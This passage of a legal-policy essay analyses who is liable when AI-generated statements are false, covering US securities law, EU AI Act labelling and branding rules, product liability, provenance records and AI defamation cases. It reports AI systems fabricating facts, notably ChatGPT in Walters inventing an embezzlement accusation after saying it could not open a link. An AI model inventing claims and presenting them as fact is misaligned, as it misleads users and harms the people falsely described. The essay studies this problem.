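No US court appears to have decided whether an AI model can be an expert under section 11, but the section's wording makes it very unlikely. An expert must be a "person", which the Securities Act defines to include companies and other organisations as well as individuals. The expert must also consent, and investors must be able to sue it. A model isn't a person under that definition, and it can't consent or be sued. An underwriter that printed a model's output would therefore still have to investigate it, even if the output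 were more accurate than an accountant's.

The model's developer could in principle consent, if its profession gives authority to the statement. A company that sells a specialised valuation model might do so for a high enough fee. The developer of a general-purpose model probably wouldn't, because it charges little for each answer and knows much less about a bond issue than the rating agencies that refused in 2010. An accounting firm that uses a model in an audit is more likely to consent than a developer. The firm remains the expert and has to show that it investigated reasonably, which would be hard if nobody there had examined the model's work.

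### Are the existing rules enough?

FINRA, the brokers' regulator, applies its existing rules to language models as it does to other technology, and much of securities law can work the same way. Liability depends on who controls a statement under *Janus*, on what the sender knew under *Lorenzo*, and on whether the underwriter investigated under section 11. None of these tests requires a human writer. The scienter requirement can also take account of what was known about the models' errors at the time. A bank that published unchecked forecasts when few people had heard of hallucination was perhaps only careless, but it may well be reckless to do so after its own tests have found invented contracts.

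Others want specific duties. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies tell investors more about how they use AI and how their boards oversee it. This would help investors judge a company's general practices, but it wouldn't show them which sentences a model had written. In June 2025, the SEC had withdrawn a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI and similar technology. That proposal wasn't aimed at false statements, so its withdrawal is little evidence of whether the law on them is adequate.

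Recent enforcement doesn't settle the argument either. In January 2025, for example, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about how far its AI could take drive-through orders without human help. Cases like this concern what people claimed AI could do, not who is responsible for a false claim that AI wrote.

The existing rules seem adequate for a prospectus, where buyers don't have to prove intent and someone must investigate any claim no expert has vouched for. They are weaker for the adviser's email. If the bank and the adviser both honestly believed in the contract, and neither was reckless, the clients have no claim under Rule 10b-5, even if either could easily have checked it. Congress and the courts accepted that gap long before language models existed, partly to limit lawsuits over honest mistakes. But such mistakes can now be produced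 far more easily with models, which makes it harder to justify leaving the clients to bear the loss.

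## European rules that attach duties to a name

In US securities law, a name on a forecast is mostly evidence of who made the statement, but in the European Union a name can itself change an organisation's legal duties. It does so under three rules, two in the AI Act (the EU's main law on artificial intelligence) and one in the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

| Rule | What a name changes | When it applies |
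|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 25 | A company that brands a high-risk AI system takes on its provider's duties | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, article 50(4) | A publisher need not label an AI-written text if a person reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for it | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | A company that brands a defective product is liable as its manufacturer | To products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |

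### Branding a high-risk AI system

The AI Act gives most of its duties to *providers*, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name. *Deployers*, who use a system in their work, have fewer. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers must ensure that these systems meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, and show regulators on request that they do.

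Under the current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, distributors, deployers and others become providers if they "put their name or trademark on a high-risk AI system" already on the market. They also become providers if they substantially modify a high-risk system or give a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The original maker then stops being the provider of that system, but has to help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. If LGFS had had such rights against S&P, it might have learned that the AAA rating depended on 15% volatility. But the original maker doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives makers of general-purpose chatbots a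 good reason to say so in their terms.

The branding rule is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". A bank that puts its logo on a vendor's system can therefore agree with the vendor that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. If the contract doesn't mention those duties, the bank takes them on. It is less clear whether a regulator would have to accept such an agreement or could still pursue the bank, which would then have to recover its costs from the vendor.

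This exception applies only to branding. A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary chatbot into one that scores loan applicants, becomes a provider regardless of what it has agreed with the vendor.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers. A bank that puts its name on a credit-scoring system in December 2026 has about a year to find out what the vendor knows about the system's errors.

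### A label or a responsible editor

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they are exempt only if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

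The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, explain the terms "published" and "public interest". A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private professional correspondence doesn't count. "Public interest" is broad and includes financial developments that people may want to debate. An AI-written report for investors on a listed company's website therefore needs a label or a review. A consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations needs neither, nor does a chatbot's news summary that only one user can see.

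Human review counts only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The publisher also loses the exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. This is a sensible precaution, since an AI tool inserted the false citation in the Amazon brief while merging drafts. Readers must also be able to find out easily who has editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

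The European Commission's code of practice on AI-generated content requires signatories outside the media to have a policy that names the person or organisation responsible and outlines the staff and procedures for reviewing texts. They don't have to document individual reviews. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. Publishers that haven't signed have to show the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

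A policy is weak evidence that anyone reviewed a particular text. It shows that the bank meant to have its notes checked, but not that an analyst compared the care-home company's debt with its accounts. Documenting every review would give better evidence, but would burden a publisher with hundreds of short items a day.

### Does the exemption hide too much?

The case for the exemption is that a label shows where a text came from, not whether it is true, a point the code itself makes. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, an "AI" label made no clear difference to how people rated the advice. Labels may also lose their meaning if most professional writing involves some AI. By contrast, a publisher that has to check the facts to avoid a label may catch errors before publication, and readers who find a mistake know whom to contact. The rule also discourages what Ye calls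 "unowned judgment", because somebody has to take responsibility for the text.

The objection is that people who later pass the text on can't see that AI wrote it. Suppose that one in ten figures in a model's drafts is wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2% of the figures wrong, while one who catches 20% leaves 8%. In the care-home example, a figure was worth checking if its chance of being wrong was above 2.5%, so the adviser should check figures that the second reviewer passed but not those that the first did. The second review may well be too superficial to qualify for the exemption, but if the publisher claims the exemption anyway, the adviser sees no label in either case.

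The exemption makes sense for readers who want to know whom to hold responsible, but it gives too little information to those who have to decide whether to check a claim. The law could serve both by requiring publishers to disclose the use of AI and name the responsible editor. The code already allows signatories to record how AI was involved and what kind of review took place, but it doesn't require them to keep this record or show it to readers.

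People who only pass on AI text don't have to label it. The European Commission doesn't regard broadcasters, online platforms and others as deployers if they just distribute content that somebody else made with AI, but it strongly encourages them to preserve existing labels. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* recommends that companies review their contracts with journalists and distributors so that whoever makes the decisions has the duty to label.

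In the EU, a report like Deloitte's Australian review could fall between these categories. A consultant's advice to a client is not published text, and a department that only commissions a report, with no control over how the consultant uses AI, is probably not a deployer. If the department then published the report, the best argument for a label would be that the consultant knew it would be published. The consultant couldn't rely on human review if nobody had looked up the references.

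### Branding a defective product

The AI Act's duties are mainly enforced by regulators, and a fine does not compensate the person who lost money. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets someone injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. They normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or link that is likely.

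A "manufacturer" includes anyone who puts their "name, trademark or other distinguishing features" on a product and so "presents themselves as its manufacturer". Lawyers call such a person an *apparent manufacturer*. The rule exists because a brand gives the impression that its owner helped to make the product or accepts responsibility for it. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but its replacement makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems used over the internet.

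Contracts have less effect here than under article 25. A bank that brands a vendor's software can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person. If the bank and the vendor are both liable, they are liable jointly and severally. The bank can waive its right to a contribution from the vendor if the vendor is a small company, but this doesn't affect what the injured person can claim. The bank also doesn't owe less because someone else's mistake contributed to the damage.

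Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Delay matters because people suing a private company generally can't rely on the directive itself and need national law to give them the claim.

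The directive's new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. Ordinary updates don't count as substantial modification, but continuous learning can.

### The horseradish column

On 31 December 2016, a column in a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. It told readers to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the instructions had a toxic reaction to the mustard oils, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*.

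The reader sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the newspaper was a defective product. The court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that it was not, because the advice was a service and the 1985 directive covered only physical goods and electricity. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Inaccurate article in newspaper is not defective product* explains that the advice was unrelated to the newspaper's presentation or use and was not one of its inherent characteristics. A harmful physical flaw, such as ink that burned the skin, would presumably have made the copy defective. *Product Liability for Information products*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

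The ruling concerns only liability without fault, so a reader can still sue a careless newspaper if national law allows it. The new directive takes the same position on information. Its preamble states that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

Suppose a chatbot had told the reader to leave the horseradish on for five hours. The chatbot is software and therefore a product, but its answer is information. The manufacturer could argue that a sentence that wouldn't lead to strict liability in a newspaper shouldn't do so in a chat window. The reader could reply that a newspaper only carries a columnist's words, whereas a chatbot's function is to produce answers, so dangerous answers are a defect in how it works. The preamble gives the reader's argument some support, because it describes software as capable of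 causing damage "through its execution" and would hold manufacturers liable for harmful behaviour that their products develop unexpectedly. That argument seems stronger for a chatbot that regularly gives dangerous health advice than for one that makes a single odd mistake, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

### A bank's chatbot and an adviser's email

In an EU version of the care-home example, the bank licenses a chatbot from a small developer and sells it to financial advisers as its own research assistant. An adviser asks it about the care-home company, gets the same false debt figure and emails it to a client, who loses €10,000 on the company's bonds.

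Article 25 wouldn't apply, even after December 2027, because answering questions about a company is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list's entry on credit assessment covers people, not companies. If the bank also sold a version that scored people applying for loans, putting its logo on that version would make the bank the provider, unless its contract left the provider's duties with the developer.

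Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. The European Commission treats a company that offers a chatbot under its own name as a provider, so the bank would probably have this duty. DLA Piper (2026) describes a similar case, a financial firm with an AI system that gives advice on its website, and notes that the vendor and the firm may share the transparency duties. Either way, the adviser could hardly claim to have thought an analyst was answering.

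The client has no such protection. The adviser is a deployer because they used the chatbot for work, but an email to one client isn't published text, so it needs no label. An email to 200 clients is harder to classify, since they are a closed group but not a small one. If the adviser put the figure in a public newsletter, article 50(4) would probably require either a label or a proper review. Checking the figure against the company's accounts would have revealed the error. But if the adviser labelled the newsletter instead, a journalist could repeat the figure without the label, because the journalist isn't a deployer.

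The client could try to claim from the bank as the chatbot's apparent manufacturer, but would face three obstacles:

1. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. The client has suffered *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that doesn't result from any of these.
2. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong debt figure makes the chatbot less useful, but not obviously less safe.
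3. The bank would argue that the figure is information, as in *Krone*.

The first is enough to defeat the claim. If the chatbot's software had instead malfunctioned and permanently wiped the holiday photographs from the adviser's personal computer, the bank might have to pay for any material loss, even though the developer wrote the code. The same rules do not cover the client's €10,000. EU law gives investors a direct claim against rating agencies, but this client would have to sue the bank or the adviser under national contract or negligence law.

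## Proposals for recording provenance and dividing liability

In the European version of the care-home example, the adviser's email needed no label, and the client could not recover the lost money under EU product law. Some proposals would attach better information to claims, so that an adviser could see how a claim issued under the bank's name was produced. Others would change who pays when a claim is false.

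### How a signed record works

C2PA is the best-known system for recording where digital content came from. It is voluntary and maintained by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". The system stores those facts in a *Content Credential*, a record cryptographically tied to one file.

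Suppose the bank publishes a chart of the care-home company's debt as an image. Its software would create the record in four steps:

1. It records facts about the file, such as which program made it, whether AI generated any of it, and which earlier files went into it.
2. It computes a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the image, and adds it to the record.
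3. It lists these entries and signs the list with a secret key. A certificate connects the key to a named signer, which may be the bank or the company that made the software.
4. It can add a time-stamp from a trusted service, and it then stores the record in the image file.

A reader's software works through the record in the opposite direction. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification, C2PA (2026), it finds the latest record, validates the signature and time-stamp, and checks that nobody has revoked the signer's certificate. It then checks the individual entries, the records of any earlier files and finally the image itself. If somebody changed a number in the chart after the bank signed it, the hash in the record would no longer match the image.

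None of these steps compares the chart with the company's accounts. If the bank signed a chart with the wrong debt figure, the record would still pass every test. EY could have signed its loyalty report too, which would have proved to readers that the false references came from EY. Such proof can help readers distinguish a real BBC story from one that an AI assistant made up. But a reader who sees a tick beside a bank's name may well assume that somebody checked the numbers.

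### Why text loses its record

People usually reuse a photograph whole, so the file can carry a record of its provenance. Many websites remove this record, and screenshots don't include it, but an invisible watermark can help software find it in a database.

Version 2.3 extended the records to plain text documents, according to C2PA's announcement. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes one method, which stores the record as invisible characters at the end of the text. An adviser who copies or retypes only the sentence they need from the middle of a research note therefore leaves the record behind. Someone who copies the whole text and changes a word keeps the record, but the hash no longer matches the text.

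C2PA's implementation guidance also allows publishers to keep the record in a separate repository. This protects it from careless copying, but a client who has only the adviser's letter would not know where to look.

Paraphrase is even harder to handle. If the adviser changes "debt is twice earnings" to "the company's debts are modest", the new sentence's hash won't match the original's. EY's claims about loyalty points reached newspaper readers in much the same way. The EU's labels for AI-written text have the same weakness.

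### A record for one claim

An adviser deciding whether to repeat the debt figure needs information about that figure, rather than about the file it came in. A useful record would have four fields.

| Field | Example for the debt figure |
|---|---|
| Source | The company's 2025 accounts, page 84: net debt on 31 December divided by earnings for the year |
| Tool | A language model (name and version) found both numbers and wrote the sentence |
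| Human checker | A named analyst compared both numbers with page 84 on 3 March |
| Correction status | No correction so far, with a link to any later ones |

The source field would help the adviser most, because it makes checking cheaper. In the earlier arithmetic, the adviser skipped a £100 check on the trusted bank's figure because it would save only £40 on average. If a page number in the source field cuts the cost to £20, the adviser should check. The field must also include the year the figure is for.

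Analysts may keep better notes if they expect somebody to ask for them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes workers who check AI output before release partly because others may ask "where did this come from?" If advisers asked banks the same question, analysts would have a similar reason to keep notes.

The checker field is the hardest to make meaningful. For safety-critical work in which a person must decide whether to accept AI output, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes that an organisation may release the output only after an authorised person records their acceptance. This rule guarantees that a named person accepted the work, but the framework leaves open whether that person judged it well or gave in to automation bias. An entry such as "compared both numbers with page 84" is better than "approved",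 because it describes something the analyst either did or did not do.

### Judgment ownership checkpoints

Ye, who coined the term "unowned judgment", proposes *judgment ownership checkpoints*. An institution would identify the decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct. In journalism these might include how a story frames the facts and interprets its sources. For the bank's note, the obvious candidates are the debt figure and the "buy" rating.

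This proposal is attractive because the bank would have to make sure that somebody understands the few judgments that matter, rather than log every prompt and revision. Ye also wants disclosures to describe what the AI did, because improving an analyst's grammar is very different from choosing the rating.

Detection software can't show which parts of a task someone left to a language model. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that the method revealed little about which parts of a review the reviewer had left to a model.

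The main objection is that a checkpoint can become one more formality. An analyst who approves forty notes a week could confirm at each checkpoint that they understand the debt figure, without opening the accounts. A supervisor could make this harder by occasionally asking the analyst, without notice, to explain a figure. Ye proposes checkpoints in a position paper with no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether they reduce errors.

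They also depend on people admitting that they used AI. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their AI use because colleagues might think them lazy. Ye would let workers disclose AI help without automatic penalty. This might have encouraged the West Midlands Police employee to mention Copilot before the report went out. But an employer still needs some way to punish people who never check anything.

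Even honest workers may not know how much a model contributed. Ye also cites a framework by Eunsu Kim and colleagues that breaks a joint task into smaller requirements and traces how the person and the AI influenced each one. Their findings suggest AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. For example, an analyst may remember choosing to mention the company's debt but not that the model chose which year's debt to use.

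### Corrections that reach copies

When EY withdrew its loyalty report, articles that cited it stayed online unchanged. Academic publishing has a partial solution. Crossref, which registers identifiers for journal articles, runs a service called Crossmark. A reader who clicks its button in an old PDF can see whether the publisher has since corrected or retracted the article. The reference manager Zotero warns users when a paper in their library appears in a database of retractions.

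Both services work because the copy still has the article's identifier. A bank could give its debt figure an identifier, and an adviser's software could store it with each letter and check for corrections every night. This seems realistic for advisers, who already keep records of what they send to whom. Newspapers would find it harder, and printed copies can't be updated.

C2PA's check for revoked certificates detects signers whose credentials are no longer valid, so it does not detect when a bank with valid credentials has found a mistake in its note.

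### Who could prevent the error most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. This leads to the *least-cost avoider* principle, which places a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party has a reason to prevent such losses whenever prevention costs less than the expected harm.

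If a model invents a debt figure, the bank is probably the least-cost avoider. One check by its analyst protects every adviser who reads the note, just as one check by a news agency protects all its newspapers. But if a model regularly confuses thousands with millions when it reads tables, its developer can fix the problem once for every bank. If the figure was correct when the bank published it but is two years old when an adviser quotes it, the adviser is the one who can most easily prevent the error, by checking the date.

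The principle therefore picks out different parties in different cases, and it requires courts to estimate, after the event, what each party's precautions would have cost. Fixed rules are more predictable, but each makes the wrong party liable in some cases.

### The organisation answers for everything under its name

A bank that publishes a note has chosen the AI tool, can read the draft before publication, and profits from readers' trust in its name. If the bank were liable for every false statement in the note, it could not shift the blame to a supplier, and the client would know whom to sue.

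Under this rule, advisers could stop checking, because the bank would always pay. An adviser would have little reason to act even on obvious signs of error, such as two different debt figures in the same note. The bank also can't know how many people will rely on what it publishes, which is the worry behind *Caparo*. It might withhold its name, as the rating agencies did in 2010, or stop publishing free research. The rule would also have to exclude statements the organisation never made, or the BBC would have to pay for stories that AI assistants invent and attribute to it.

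### Each relayer answers for what it could check

This rule would treat a lawyer who cites a non-existent case more harshly than an adviser who passes on a rating that nobody outside the agency can test. It would add a second check where checking is easy and cover errors that relayers introduce themselves. It is more lenient than libel's repetition rule, which applies however hard the statement was to verify.

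However, the rule could reward incompetence, because a firm that employs nobody able to read a set of accounts would owe less than one that does. Courts can avoid this by asking what a competent adviser could have checked, rather than what this one could. The rule also leaves a gap when nobody who passed the claim on could have found the error. The councils that bought the Rembrandt notes could recover their losses from S&P, which issued the rating, only because liability extended to the issuer as well as to those who passed the rating on.

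### The developer answers for false output

A developer can test a model on far more questions than any bank can, and it may be the only party able to change how the model works. If other people always pay for the model's errors, the developer has less reason to spend money reducing them. But the developer usually doesn't know what a user will do with an answer, and the user may be able to check the answer in five minutes. Courts have begun to consider developers' liability, mostly in defamation cases.

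In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after more requests it invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published it.

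Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The judge gave three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted he suffered no actual damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model known to hallucinate. The judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* by the law professor Eric Goldman. Walters also gave no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to show much about other cases, and he points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

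The chain in *Walters* is also unusual because the relayer checked the claim and did not pass it on. Other claimants allege more harm. The Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe falsely that the state's attorney general had sued the company (PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*).

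In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a similar claim against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false reports of sexual assault and criminal convictions. Starbuck had earlier dropped a suit against Meta over its chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

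Judge Adams did not decide that Google had defamed anyone, because a claimant at this stage in Delaware needs only a conceivable case. She accepted for now Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had generated an admission that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a number that may also be fabricated. A more important difference from *Walters* is that Starbuck says he warned Google's lawyers before the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that the right people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing, Google will find it much harder to present the errors as unavoidable.

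A regional court in Munich went further in May 2026, ordering Google to stop making false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). When a user typed in one publisher's name, Google itself suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, although none of the linked pages connected them.

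The Munich court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims found in none of the sources. It reasoned that Google could compare an overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. The publishers also couldn't sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the false claims. The court's reasoning is close to Calabresi's, although the court didn't put it that way.

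The order prohibits further statements but does not award damages, and German law allows such an order even if the defendant wasn't at fault. Google announced that it would appeal, according to DW's Connor, so the order is not yet a settled precedent.

### What disclaimers achieve

The three courts treated warnings about AI errors differently. In *Walters*, Riehl had seen several warnings, which helped OpenAI win. Judge Adams refused to consider Google's warnings until the evidence shows which ones users saw. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. It found that nothing in the overview itself indicated that it might be unreliable, and added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

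Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. The warning also reaches only part of the chain. The analyst sees it on screen and has a reason to check, but the bank's note leaves it out, so the client never sees it. A disclaimer is therefore a fairly good argument for moving a loss from the developer to the bank, but a poor one for leaving it with the client.

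These cases would not directly help the client in the care-home example, because defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, and the client lost money by believing one.

### Everyone shares the loss

Sharing the loss seems fair when several people contributed to it, and it leaves each of them with some reason to be careful. Suppose a false note costs a client £90,000 and a court finds the developer, the bank and the adviser equally responsible, but the adviser is insolvent and can pay nothing.

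Under proportionate liability, which the trial judge applied to S&P and ABN AMRO in *Bathurst*, the developer and the bank pay £30,000 each, so the client recovers £60,000 and bears the adviser's share. If each party is liable for the whole loss, the client recovers £90,000. The bank might pay all of it and then claim £45,000 from the developer, if the court divides the adviser's share equally between the bank and the developer.

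The case for the second rule is that the client did nothing wrong. The objection is that a bank could have to pay £90,000 when others were mostly to blame. A bank can at least require an adviser it works with to have insurance, but it can't require that of a stranger who quotes its research.

Sharing liability can also leave nobody with enough reason to check. Suppose a thorough review of the note costs £2,000 and would catch 80% of errors, and that 5% of such notes contain an error that would cause a £90,000 loss. A review prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × £90,000 = £3,600, so somebody should carry it out. The table shows the most that any single party would expect to save by reviewing the note, if everyone knows that the adviser can't pay.

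| Rule | Client recovers | Largest expected saving from a £2,000 review |
|---|---|---|
| The bank answers for everything | £90,000 | £3,600 (bank) |
| The bank and adviser each owe half, because both could have checked | £45,000 | £1,800 (bank) |
| The developer answers for everything | £90,000 | £3,600 (developer) |
| Three equal shares, and each party owes only its own | £60,000 | £1,200 (bank or developer) |
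| Three equal shares, but each party is liable for the whole | £90,000 | £1,800 (bank or developer) |

The review is worthwhile only under the rules that put the entire loss on one party. Even then, the developer would probably spend the money on improving the model instead of reviewing individual notes. The adviser has no reason to check under any of the rules, because they can't pay for the loss and have little to lose except their reputation.

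The problem disappears when checks are cheap. If comparing the debt figure with the accounts costs £100, the bank would do it under every rule except the one that makes the developer pay for everything. For expensive checks, a court could keep shared liability but divide it unequally. The bank would review the note if it expected to bear more than about 56% of the loss, so giving the largest share to the least-cost avoider would achieve much of what Calabresi wanted.

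### Insurance and supplier contracts

These calculations assume that the bank pays its own share, but an insurer often pays instead, as LGFS's insurer had to over the Rembrandt notes. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies.

An insurance exclusion for AI errors would give a bank more reason to check its model's work, because the bank would bear the loss itself. The same exclusion could bankrupt a small advice firm, and the client would then recover nothing from the firm under any liability rule. It also gives a firm a reason to insist that a person made the mistake, which discourages the honest disclosure that Ye wants. An insurer could instead cover AI errors on condition that the firm keeps claim-level records, which would help to settle who made the mistake.

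Contracts can move the cost again. In its defence against Walters, OpenAI cited its terms of use, which make users "responsible" for ChatGPT's output, and described ChatGPT as a private drafting tool (Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*). Terms like these may stop a bank from recovering its losses from the developer, but they generally don't bind a client or a person defamed by the output, because neither agreed to them.

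A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, such as an *indemnity*, in which the developer promises to reimburse it for certain claims. Such contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often developers agree to this. The bank could also ask the developer to report known types of error promptly. That might be more useful than an indemnity, since a bank that learns that the model misreads debt tables can correct its notes before a client buys the bonds.
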